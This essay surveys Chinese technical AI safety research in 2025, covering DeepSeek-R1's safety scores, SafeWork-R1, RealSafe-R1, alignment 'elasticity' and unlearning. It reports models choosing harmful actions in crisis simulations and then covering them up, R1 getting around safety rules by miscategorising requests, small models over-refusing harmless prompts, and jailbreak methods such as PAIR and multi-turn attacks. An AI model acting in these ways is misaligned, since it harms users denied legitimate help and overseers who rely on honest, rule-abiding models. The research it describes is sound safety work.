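# Chinese technical AI safety and alignment research in 2025

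## Who did the research and what counts as AI safety in China

Technical AI safety research is the study of how AI models can cause harm and how their developers can prevent it. In China, most of this work comes from universities and a few state-backed laboratories, and a smaller share comes from companies. The field existed before 2025 but grew quickly that year, in large part because of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. The Hangzhou company DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 and let anyone download it. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the release shook financial markets worldwide and sped up Chinese efforts to build and spread advanced AI. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, soon met Premier Li Qiang and President Xi Jinping.

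R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can copy its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter inputs and outputs, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. DeepSeek had no such control over the copies of R1 that other people ran, so the research became urgent when the first safety tests of the model revealed serious weaknesses.

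DeepSeek's R1 let university groups study a model close to the best in the world without training one themselves, which would have cost far more than most academic budgets allow. They could read R1's written reasoning in full, whereas OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its comparable model, o1. They could also examine R1's internal activity, or train the model further and see how its refusals changed. DeepSeek also published six smaller models trained on R1's outputs, the smallest of which runs on a single graphics card.

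### Terms

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. At that stage it will continue a passage about making explosives just as it would one about making bread. Alignment is the training that makes a model's behaviour follow human intentions and values. It usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For alignment, these are good answers to ordinary questions and refusals of dangerous ones.

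Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer uses thousands of these choices to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer by predicting how much a person would like it. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model keeps the language model from settling on odd text that happens to score well. The method depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as models do work their supervisors cannot easily check. Researchers working on scalable oversight look for ways around this problem.

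Reasoning models such as R1 go through another round of reinforcement learning, largely on math and programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. They learn to produce a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Safety researchers have to consider this reasoning as well as the answer, because a model can set out dangerous details in its reasoning and then refuse in its answer.

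A jailbreak is a prompt written to get an answer that safety training should prevent, for instance by presenting the request as fiction or building up to it over several turns. Over-refusal is the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a harmless question, such as how to kill a stuck computer process, because it resembles a harmful one. The two have to be measured together because a model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless.

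### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which affects what people count as AI safety research. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that follows the field, distinguishes the two English terms in its survey *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It defines safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and security as protection of the systems themselves against attack. Some subjects fall under both, including the use of AI for cyberattacks or for developing biological weapons.

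In China the word *anquan* also covers content security, the regulatory aim of keeping prohibited material out of what models write. The 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which Singer and colleagues describe as focused mainly on politically sensitive content. A company can therefore do a good deal of compulsory safety testing without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for Concordia AI, Ng points out that developers already have to register and assess their models, so regulators could add biological weapons to the risks they must assess.

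In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) is less hopeful, arguing that the shared word blurs the boundary between frontier risk (severe harm from the most capable models), public safety and the security of the regime. Lee also argues that Chinese developers worry first about content violations because those can endanger their business now. This seems right about companies but applies less to university researchers, who mostly publish papers and do not run public chatbots.

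A single institution can use both meanings of AI safety. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers biological and chemical harms, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. They also built FLAMES, which tests for ordinary harmlessness along with Chinese values such as harmony. Both produce what could be called a safety score, so readers need to know which questions each test contains before comparing scores.

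### The research groups

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory led by Zhou Bowen, is probably the largest contributor to Chinese AI safety research. It co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers that Concordia AI counted for its July 2026 report, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The lab also proposed the AI-45° Law, the principle that safety and capability should rise together.

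Yang Yaodong leads alignment work at Peking University's PAIR lab. His earlier papers include one on weak-to-strong correction, in which a small model learns to revise a larger model's answers, and others on alignment as both a social and a technical problem.

At Tsinghua University, Huang Minlie's group works on conversational AI, another group studies natural language processing, and a third has attacked image-reading models with doctored pictures. Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, heads an institute there whose vice dean, Xu Wei, was a senior author of *Nuclear Deployed* in March 2025. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*, the paper tested 12 language models in 14,400 simulated runs of high-stakes decisions, such as those in a war or a pandemic. Many of the models chose harmful actions without any malicious prompt and then tried to cover them up.

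A natural language processing group at Fudan University in Shanghai has published on watermarking (hidden marks that identify machine-written text), removing dangerous knowledge from models, and the safety of models that use software tools. A separate Fudan group of computer security researchers around Yang Min tests whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other machines.

Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu proposed a method for scalable oversight. When an answer is too hard to judge directly, people judge a critique of it, or a critique of that critique. In the experiments that Concordia AI describes, human judges often found this easier and were more accurate at it, but current AI models were poor at critiquing their own work in this way. The method may therefore help human supervisors but not yet offer a way to automate their work.

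Zeng Yi, a professor at the academy's Institute of Automation, also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI). Singer and colleagues liken it to an AI safety institute for the Beijing municipality, and it appears to run safety evaluations of Chinese models. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks and signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

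It is harder to find out what company teams are doing. In January 2025, Alibaba's research academy published a method in which two strong models debate each other to help a weaker model learn to supervise stronger ones. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* also notes a 2025 Alibaba report on the company's alignment measures, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and content screening. ByteDance has a responsible AI team that has published papers. Lee notes that DeepSeek reportedly tests its own models for frontier risks and keeps the results private.

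Chinese developers usually keep their safety results private. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had results available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may well have tested many of the others privately, but outsiders can't check. This is one reason so much of the evidence about Chinese models comes from universities and state-backed laboratories.

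In December 2024, 17 firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary commitments to fund dedicated safety teams, carry out red teaming, allow outside oversight and support frontier safety research. The industry alliance behind the commitments has no binding way to enforce them, but a government-affiliated think tank that works with it asked the signatories to report their progress by March 2025.

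### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Several of these groups came together in February 2025, when Chinese institutions announced the China AI Safety and Development Association at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Concordia AI lists eight founding members:

- Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, all state-backed laboratories
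- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development, both government-affiliated think tanks

Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who advises China's State Council, presented the association as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up since 2023. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, made the same claim in a newspaper article.

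The two bodies are comparable in diplomacy but in little else. The British institute began with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff, and it tests frontier models. When Singer and colleagues examined the Chinese association in June 2025, they found that it had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and that its website was only in English. They saw few signs that it would take on domestic work such as testing models, and concluded that its main function was to represent China abroad. Its name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

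The association's relationship to the government was unclear at first. Fu wrote that it had government support, but no official had said so publicly. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that by October an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had confirmed this support, though they still found no dedicated staff or budget. In July the association hosted the first plenary on AI safety in the history of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference.

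The association's testing capacity lies with its members. Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of AI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology all evaluate models for risks ranging from damage to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that it is sometimes unclear what these evaluations involve and how good they are. The evaluations began before the association existed, so its launch added a point of contact for foreign governments but, as far as outsiders can tell, no new research.

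### Counting the papers

Most figures for the size of the field come from Concordia AI. For its 2024 report, it collected papers and preprints released since April 2023 with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It kept only those on frontier models, meaning large general-purpose models and AI models for scientific research, and accepted that this would leave out many safety papers on smaller models. It also excluded work on military weapons, data security, and the physical and digital protection of AI systems. It included work on misuse for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons, and on how well models withstand adversarial attack.

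On this basis, Concordia AI counted an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before its May 2024 report, up from 6 a month over the preceding seven. Alignment was the most common subject, and research into the inner workings of frontier models was scarce. The only figure for 2025 is around 36 papers in June, which EconoTimes takes from the July 2026 report, along with 57 for April 2026. These are single-month counts, not averages, and researchers tend to post papers in clusters around conference deadlines. Output very likely rose a great deal between early 2024 and mid-2025. The figures suggest that it roughly doubled or more, but they aren't enough to establish the rate.

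Changes in the number of research groups are also hard to interpret. Concordia AI counts a group as "key" if at least one of its researchers is among the last two or three authors, usually the senior ones, on at least three papers in the database. It counted 11 such groups in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Output had risen, and the number of groups fell mainly because Concordia AI had raised the threshold. The 2026 report identifies 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities. Some of that increase must reflect real growth, but how much depends on whether the threshold stayed the same.

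The counts might also rise without any greater interest in safety. As large models become cheap to use, researchers run experiments on them that they would once have run on small models, and their papers then qualify for the database. R1 and related smaller models probably had some of this effect in 2025.

A count of papers gives a minor preprint the same weight as a major experiment, leaves out private testing by companies, and does not show whether any developer used the results. It does not measure funding either. Nick Corvino, whose October 2026 essay EconoTimes cites, wrote that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", which could be true even if universities are publishing more papers.

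Concordia AI's newsletters describe individual papers. The issue for the first quarter of 2025 covers seven, on dangerous chemical knowledge, agents in simulated crises, scalable oversight and the internal workings of models. The editors chose them as noteworthy from what they call a large number, so they are a poor guide to what the average Chinese safety paper is about. Concordia AI also wrote a framework for managing frontier risks with Shanghai AI Lab in 2025, and its selection probably leans towards the risks it works on itself.

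## Can safety grow along with capability?

Many AI researchers expect a trade-off between safety and capability. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can make it worse at math, and training it to reason can weaken its refusals. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University think developers can avoid this trade-off, and that reasoning can itself make models safer. A model that can work out the consequences of an answer should be better at recognising when it would help someone commit a crime.

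### The AI-45° Law

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed the principle behind much of this work, that safety and capability "should ideally" rise at the same rate. Plotted against each other, they would trace a line at 45 degrees, though the law allows some deviation. The law is a goal, not an observed pattern, and the paper says that safety lags far behind capability. The paper also draws two thresholds below the diagonal. At the yellow line, a model's capabilities are approaching a dangerous level and developers should begin stricter testing. The red line marks risks of irreversible catastrophe, such as models that replicate themselves or help to develop weapons.

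*R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later position paper from the same lab, states the principle more strongly, saying that safety and capability "must coevolve". It adds that being above the line has a drawback, because too much caution could hold back innovation for no benefit. In its plot of leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4, all score much higher on capability than on safety.

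That gap is hard to interpret because safety and capability have no common unit. An 80% score on a math test and an 80% score on a jailbreak test don't represent equal amounts of capability and safety, so the angle of the line depends on which tests researchers choose and how they scale the axes. The law works better as a statement of priorities than as a measurement. Researchers can, however, test the weaker claim that a single training process can raise both safety and capability.

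Yang and colleagues describe three layers of methods for making safety grow along with capability. In the first, a model learns approximate human values from examples. In the second, people can intervene by giving feedback or changing the model's internal workings. In the third, the model reflects on its own reasoning and corrects it. They place OpenAI's o1 at a basic level of the third layer because it checks safety policies as it reasons. R1 could reason about as well as o1, so it was an early test of whether the ability to reason also makes a model safer.

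### How reasoning training affects safety

Learning to reason did not make R1 safer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) rates the model's inherent safety as "moderate", comparable to that of a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Inherent safety here excludes the external risk controls on DeepSeek's own service, which compare each query with a list of keywords, then have DeepSeek's earlier model V3 review any flagged conversation and decide whether to retract it. The rating comes from a safety report that uses benchmark scores from April 2025, three months after the model's release.

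V3 is also the most useful model to compare with R1, because DeepSeek trained both from the same base model but V3 answers without a long chain of thought. The company wrote 560 questions in Chinese, covering 28 kinds of harm, and translated them into English. GPT-4o judged the models' answers. Without risk controls, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and V3 to 17.6%. When DeepSeek combined the questions with jailbreak prompts, the rates rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3. GPT-4o's own rate rose only from 22.0% to 30.4%, so "moderate" fairly describes R1's safety on direct questions but overstates its resistance to attack. The external controls reduced R1's rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, mostly by rejecting the prompts.

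Results on the public benchmarks in the same report were more mixed. R1 and V3 scored within about two points of each other on five of the six. On the sixth, HarmBench, R1 scored 35.0 without risk controls and V3 scored 67.0 (higher is safer). DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result largely to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, which are much less serious than requests for instructions for explosives. R1's score rose to 58.0 when the evaluators looked only at its final answers, so much of the unsafe material was in its reasoning.

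*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025), a study led from two Canadian institutions, also found R1 more likely than V3 to produce harmful information. R1 was also good at writing jailbreaks that worked on other models too. But R1 and V3 differ in more than reasoning. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards, including its reward for safe answers, only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. Different safety training might have narrowed the gap.

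In *SafeMLRM*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in models that process images as well as text. The team, from two Singapore universities and the University of Science and Technology of China, compared five reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. On average, the reasoning models complied with 59.52% of harmful requests and the ordinary models with 28.22%, though the abstract gives a larger gap of 37.44%. The team calls this loss of safety the "reasoning tax". The gap was still about 26 points when they ignored the reasoning and judged only the answers.

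The team's detailed scores suggest that most of this loss of safety occurs on plainly worded requests. When the team hid the harmful request in an image, three of the four original models already did so badly that reasoning training could make them little worse. Mulberry-Llama, one of the reasoning models, was somewhat safer than its original on plain requests but gave more harmful answers under the image attacks. I therefore would not treat it as a blueprint for safer designs, though the team suggests it could be one.

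Some findings were also encouraging for the Shanghai view. In 12% to 17% of cases, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, the models produced harmful material while reasoning but still gave a safe answer. *Think in Safety* (2025) describes a method that builds on this tendency and reports better safety on several benchmarks when models correct themselves as they reason.

These results show that training models for reasoning, with little or no attention to safety, tends to make them less safe. None of them refutes the claim that safety and capability can rise together. Yang and colleagues propose training for both, so they would expect these results.

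### SafeWork-R1

Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *SafeWork-R1*, tried to do this with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that can process images. The lab first built three verifiers, which serve as its reward models:

- The safety verifier sorts answers into six categories. One of them is "unnecessary refusal", so a model cannot earn a perfect score by refusing everything.
- The value verifier judges whether an answer fits human values, using more than 80,000 examples from over 70 kinds of situation. If a prompt is malicious, a good answer has to steer the conversation somewhere constructive.
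- The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses. The lab trained it to mark down correct answers that the answering model could not reproduce consistently.

Training then had four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on long chains of thought, many of them written by stronger models, taught the model to reason at length.
2. Reinforcement learning came in two phases, the first for general ability alone and the second for safety, values and general ability together.
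3. A further round favoured shorter reasoning. For each general question, the algorithm sorted the model's attempts by length and gave the shorter half a small bonus. The lab's argument is that a model that writes more has more chances to write something harmful.
4. In the last stage, the model learned to search for information and to state how confident it was in its answers.

In the second stage, the team trained capability before safety for two reasons. A more capable model understands complicated prompts better, which should help it to spot risks. The team had also seen safety decline when training on hard tasks followed safety training, a problem close to what Peking University researchers call elasticity. This decline limits what the project can show, since SafeWork-R1 may be safe partly because its safety training came late. Someone who downloaded the model and trained it further on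 hard problems might well undo some of that safety training.

The main results show gains in both safety and capability. The average score on four safety benchmarks rose from 63.4% for the original model to 89.2%, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 84.1%. The largest gain, from 38.2% to 90.5%, was on a test that pairs harmless text with a harmless image, where a careless answer to the combination would be unsafe. The average on five tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 61.2% to 68.9%.

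The model also dropped from 75.7% to 70.9% on one of the three tasks in a benchmark of moral judgment, the one that tests its responses, though it improved on the other two. On IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions, it fell from 86.3% to 74.9%. The report describes this as "no significant drop", which is hard to accept for a loss of more than 11 points. Following instructions is a large part of what makes a model useful, so the model's capabilities held up less well than the average suggests.

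SafeWork-R1 accepted 99.2% of harmless prompts on XSTest, a set of questions that resemble dangerous ones, up from 91.2% for the original model. The lab counted anything short of a full refusal as acceptance, including partial or heavily hedged answers. Even so, the model clearly did not become safe by refusing everything.

The jailbreak results call for more caution. Under attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the share of harmless responses rose from 60.62% to 90.24%, compared with 81.02% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the safety verifier that judged these tests had also supplied rewards during training. Training therefore rewarded any harmful answers that the verifier mistook for safe ones, and the verifier would make the same mistakes in the test. The comparison with Claude is also uneven, because Anthropic did not train Claude on rewards from this verifier.

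The authors found signs of this problem when they read some of the conversations themselves. SafeWork-R1 tended to add warnings to its responses, and when an answer contained harmful material, the verifier's score did not reflect how harmful it was. They acknowledge this limitation of their evaluation. Several of the other benchmarks used different judges, so the improvement isn't necessarily illusory, but I would put little weight on the exact figures for jailbreaks.

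Most of the report's comparisons are with a model that had not yet learned to reason at length, so they cannot separate the effects of safety training from those of reasoning training. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to doing so, the lab applied its reinforcement learning to the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which could already reason. Harmful behaviour on the StrongREJECT benchmark fell from 62.0% to 0.2%. Scores on a math test and a graduate-level science test fell by about one point each, while scores on a harder math test and two others rose by seven to nine points. This is probably the report's best evidence that a reasoning model can become much safer without losing its ability to reason, though the lab was also training for general ability at the same time.

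### RealSafe-R1

In *RealSafe-R1*, a Tsinghua-led team (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tried a much simpler method. They noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a request in its reasoning and then complied anyway. For example, when asked how to hold a large event without alerting the police, it considered the ethics and then recommended encrypted messaging. The team concluded that the model could already recognise danger and mainly needed to learn how to respond to it.

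They gave R1 harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, and told it to look for risks while thinking and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one. They discarded every response that did not contain an explicit refusal, which left 10,000 responses to harmful requests and 5,000 to jailbreak prompts. They then fine-tuned five of the smaller R1 models on the resulting 15,000 chains of thought. The examples matched the smaller models' existing reasoning style because R1 had written them. Training on earlier safety datasets, which consisted of short, direct refusals, tended to damage reasoning.

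The team had first considered giving R1 detailed safety policies and letting it decide which requests to refuse. But R1 sometimes used its reasoning to get around the stricter rules by placing a dangerous request in a more permissive category, so reasoning ability can evidently help a model evade safety rules as well as recognize risks.

The table gives results before and after training. The harm score runs from 0 to 1. PAIR is an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. The harmless prompts are from XSTest.

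| Model size (parameters) | Harm score, plain harmful prompts | Harm score, PAIR attack | Full compliance with harmless prompts | Average on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.62 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.02 | 78.4% → 18.4% | 37.6 → 37.4 |
| 7 billion | 0.44 → 0.00 | 0.61 → 0.11 | 90.0% → 9.6% | 55.7 → 56.0 |
| 8 billion | 0.36 → 0.00 | 0.71 → 0.25 | 90.8% → 56.8% | 54.1 → 55.1 |
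| 14 billion | 0.30 → 0.00 | 0.72 → 0.15 | 94.0% → 74.8% | 66.4 → 68.7 |
| 32 billion | 0.25 → 0.00 | 0.73 → 0.27 | 94.0% → 79.2% | 69.7 → 70.3 |

The gains in safety are large, and reasoning ability was almost unchanged. The 32-billion-parameter model's general average rose only because of a truthfulness test, while its math and programming scores were flat or slightly lower. But the paper reports only "a slight increase in refusals" of harmless prompts, which does not match its table. Even the largest model went from fully answering 94.0% of these prompts to 79.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model fully answered fewer than one in ten, which would make it useless for many ordinary purposes. In one of the paper's examples, the largest model refused to say how best to "execute a risky plan".

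The general tests could not reveal this problem because they consist largely of math, science and programming questions, which rarely look dangerous. A model can therefore keep its full score while refusing a nurse's question about overdoses.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the likely cause was the lack of harmless requests in their training data. Every example ended in a refusal, and the smaller models seem to have learned to refuse almost anything that sounded risky. The larger models were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which fits Shanghai AI Lab's argument that capability helps safety. Size may not be the whole explanation, though. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, only the two worst models came from versions of Qwen specialised in math.

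SafeWork-R1's results also suggest that over-refusal on this scale is avoidable. Shanghai AI Lab's 7-billion-parameter model accepted 98.8% of harmless prompts, counting everything except full refusals. By the same looser standard, RealSafe-R1's 7-billion-parameter model accepted 11.2% and its 32-billion-parameter model 81.2%. The two teams started from different models and may have judged refusals differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of almost 90 points between the 7-billion-parameter models. A more plausible explanation is that Shanghai AI Lab included 20,000 normal, safe queries in its safety verifier's training data and kept training for general ability alongside safety.

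An earlier method, SafeChain, had the opposite problem. In the RealSafe-R1 team's tests, the 8-billion-parameter SafeChain model fully answered 97.6% of harmless prompts, but its harm score under the PAIR attack was 0.68, only slightly lower than the original model's 0.71.

### Scoring the steps and limiting the harm

RealSafe-R1 took its approach to choosing harmful prompts from STAIR, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. STAIR relies more heavily on reasoning. It explores several ways of continuing a chain of thought, scores the steps for safety and helpfulness, and uses the better ones for training. Because STAIR scores individual steps and not only the final answer, a model can learn where its reasoning went wrong.

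SafeWork-R1 includes a related technique that works while the model is answering. At each step the model generates four possible continuations, and separate models score them for safety, values and knowledge. Another component weights the scores according to the prompt. On the lab's own set of 1,000 safety prompts, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8. Accuracy on knowledge questions improved less, from 49.2% to 54.3%. The paper suggests that safety benefits more because good responses to dangerous requests are much more alike than good answers to factual questions. The safety verifier did the scoring here too, so the earlier caution applies.

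Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University has tackled the trade-off in the training objective itself. Its Align-Anything project extends alignment training from text to images, audio and video. Safe RLHF-V, for models that read images, treats safety as a constraint. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a single reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness in one score, so a very helpful answer can make up for being somewhat dangerous. Safe RLHF-V uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Training maximises

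R − λ(C − d)

where R is the expected reward, C is the expected cost, d is the highest cost the developer will accept, and λ is the weight on the constraint. The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Developers therefore choose how much harm to tolerate, and the algorithm works out how heavily to penalise it.

SafeWork-R1's fourth stage uses the same kind of mathematics to raise accuracy while limiting overconfidence. These goals often conflict, but both improved across four benchmarks that required searching for information. Average accuracy rose from 26% to 43%, and the share of answers that were confident and wrong fell from 43% to 8%. However, overconfidence is easier to measure than harm because each question has a known answer. A constraint on harm is limited by the accuracy of its cost model, which can make the same kinds of mistakes as SafeWork-R1's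 verifier.

### What would settle the question

The cleanest test would compare two copies of one base model on hard problems, one trained on reasoning data alone and the other on the same data plus safety training. Researchers could then measure how much safety training reduces performance, which they cannot do by comparing a safety-trained model with an older, weaker one.

Both copies would then need three more tests. People or models with no part in the training should judge the answers. The researchers should report how many harmless but risky-sounding requests each copy answers in full, using one definition of refusal throughout. Finally, attackers should know how the defence works and be free to adapt to it, since a model can learn to resist a fixed set of jailbreaks without becoming much harder to break.

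If the second copy did as well as the first on hard problems and harmless requests and still resisted these attackers, that would be strong evidence for Shanghai AI Lab's view. I suspect it would do as well on both, given enough harmless examples in training, but I'm much less sure it would resist the attackers.

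## Does trained alignment last?

Developers usually test a model's safety before they release it, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Many researchers think current alignment is too shallow to survive further training. In their view, alignment training changes which answers a model tends to give but keeps most of what it learned from its original data, so a little more training can bring the old behaviour back. Shanghai AI Lab had seen something similar when it decided to train SafeWork-R1 for capability before training it for safety.

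Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University has made the strongest case for this view in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at ACL 2025, a leading conference on language processing. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. The group calls the underlying tendency elasticity, because a model seems to spring back towards its behaviour before alignment.

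### The argument from compression

The argument starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). A standard coding method can store the token that comes next in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the training text, so it also shortens the code for that text.

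A model has a limited number of parameters, so it cannot compress its training data perfectly. Ji and colleagues picture the possible responses in a dataset as a branching tree. A model can represent only the upper layers of the tree, though a larger model can represent more layers. When a model learns from several datasets, they share one tree, and each dataset's influence on the weight of a branch is proportional to the dataset's size. Pre-training, the first stage of training, uses far more text than alignment does, so the pre-training text dominates the tree.

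Suppose someone now fine-tunes the model on a third dataset, much smaller than the alignment data. Let Δ₁ be the resulting change in how well the model compresses the pre-training data, and Δ₂ the change for the alignment data. The paper's main theorem states that, up to a constant factor,

Δ₂ / Δ₁ ≈ (size of pre-training data) / (size of alignment data)

As an invented example, a model might be trained on 1 trillion words of pre-training text and 1 billion words of alignment examples, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. If fine-tuning on 10 million new words makes the model worse by 0.001 bits per word on the pre-training text, it should make it worse by roughly 1 bit per word on the alignment examples. The model would still write fluently but would have lost much of its alignment. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring much further.

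The theory predicts two effects, resistance and rebound. Resistance means that a pre-trained model tends to keep its original behaviour, so aligning it is harder than reversing the alignment. Rebound means that the further alignment has moved a model from its original behaviour, the faster the model returns to it when trained in the opposite direction.

### Testing resistance and rebound

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned three Llama models, with 7, 8 and 13 billion parameters, and saved each one at three points during training. They then trained later versions on answers from earlier ones, and earlier versions on answers from later ones. The later versions had a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, meaning they predicted the answers they were trained on more accurately. The difference in loss ranged from a negligible 0.0002 to almost 0.1.

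The consistency is impressive, but the test is indirect. Training in the two directions used different answers, and earlier versions may simply have written answers that were easier to predict. Every saved version had also received some fine-tuning, so none of the comparisons involved a return to the pre-trained model.

In the rebound experiments, which are closer to the practical worry, the team trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples and then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster at the start of negative training. The decline then slowed, which the team attributes to the models nearing their pre-trained behaviour.

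Rebound also grew with model size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. Among saved versions of a small model called TinyLlama, those with more pre-training data showed the same pattern. The TinyLlama result is probably the best evidence for the theory specifically, since more pre-training data should make the size ratio larger.

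A 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded, but the team tested it only on film reviews. Rebound also occurred on film reviews when the team used a different training method, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and when the negative training came first. For safe and unsafe answers, the largest model tested for rebound had 7 billion parameters. The paper therefore shows that elasticity is common in small models, but it is less clear how strongly elasticity affects the safety of large ones.

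### Where the theory is open to question

The theorem assumes that every dataset has the same heavy-tailed distribution of responses, in which a few are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this their main theoretical limitation. This assumption seems doubtful for alignment data, which may contain thousands of refusals that all begin with the same apology.

The theorem also assumes the model learned from all three datasets together. In practice, developers train on datasets in sequence, and the most recent data can have a disproportionate influence for its size. The theory covers any small disturbance, but the main experiments used data chosen to oppose the earlier training. A model that is trained on unfavourable reviews and learns to write them may just be learning its new task.

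The theorem's definitions also seem inconsistent. It uses a "normalized" compression rate, equal to a constant minus the ordinary rate. A lower ordinary rate means better compression, so a higher normalized rate should too, yet the paper treats a higher normalized rate as worse. The direction affects how to read the theorem, which has both normalized rates rising as the new dataset grows. This may just be a notation error, but until someone resolves it, the experiments are better evidence for elasticity than the proof is.

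A later study answers one of these objections. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide variety of styles. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. Models trained on the narrower sets lost their safety faster, so the effect does not require opposing data.

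Their explanation depends on how repetitive a model's answers are. In the simplest version of their theory, the force pulling a model back is

−p₊ Σ aᵢ² + p₋ Σ bᵢ²

Here p₊ is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer, and p₋ is the probability that it does not. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token within aligned answers, and the bᵢ are the corresponding probabilities for unaligned answers. In a well-aligned model p₊ is close to 1, so the force is negative and reduces alignment. The sum of squares is large when the answers nearly always use the same words, so a model that has learned one stock refusal should rebound most strongly. Developers could try to reduce this rebound by writing more varied safety data.

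The same formula implies that misalignment is unstable too. The team trained models on data that made them broadly misaligned, then removed most of the bad behaviour with a few steps of training on harmless data. A few steps of training on harmful data brought it back just as easily. In a related test, Huang and colleagues trained models on safe answers, reversed the training until their scores returned to the starting level, and then repeated the safe training. The longer the original training had lasted, the faster the models relearned. Alignment training had evidently left a trace that a test of behaviour could not detect, and the theory of elasticity does not explain this. These experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about alignment by reinforcement learning.

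### Removing knowledge for good

If alignment only suppresses a behaviour, removing the knowledge behind it might work better. Unlearning methods try to make a model act as though it had never seen certain data. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue et al., 2025), a study led from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, found that the knowledge often returns.

One of their experiments used Yi-6B, a Chinese open-weight model, and a "forget set" of scientific abstracts and computer code. The original model was 78.9% accurate on this material. One unlearning method, which trains the model to do badly on the forget set while limiting changes elsewhere, reduced its accuracy to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. One round of retraining on the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

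Recovery is easiest when someone retrains a model on the forget set, because they must already have the material. Retraining on related or even unrelated text also restored some of the lost performance, though more slowly, which is harder to explain if the knowledge was gone. The team also compared the models' internal activity before and after unlearning, and found that much of its structure could remain even when accuracy collapsed.

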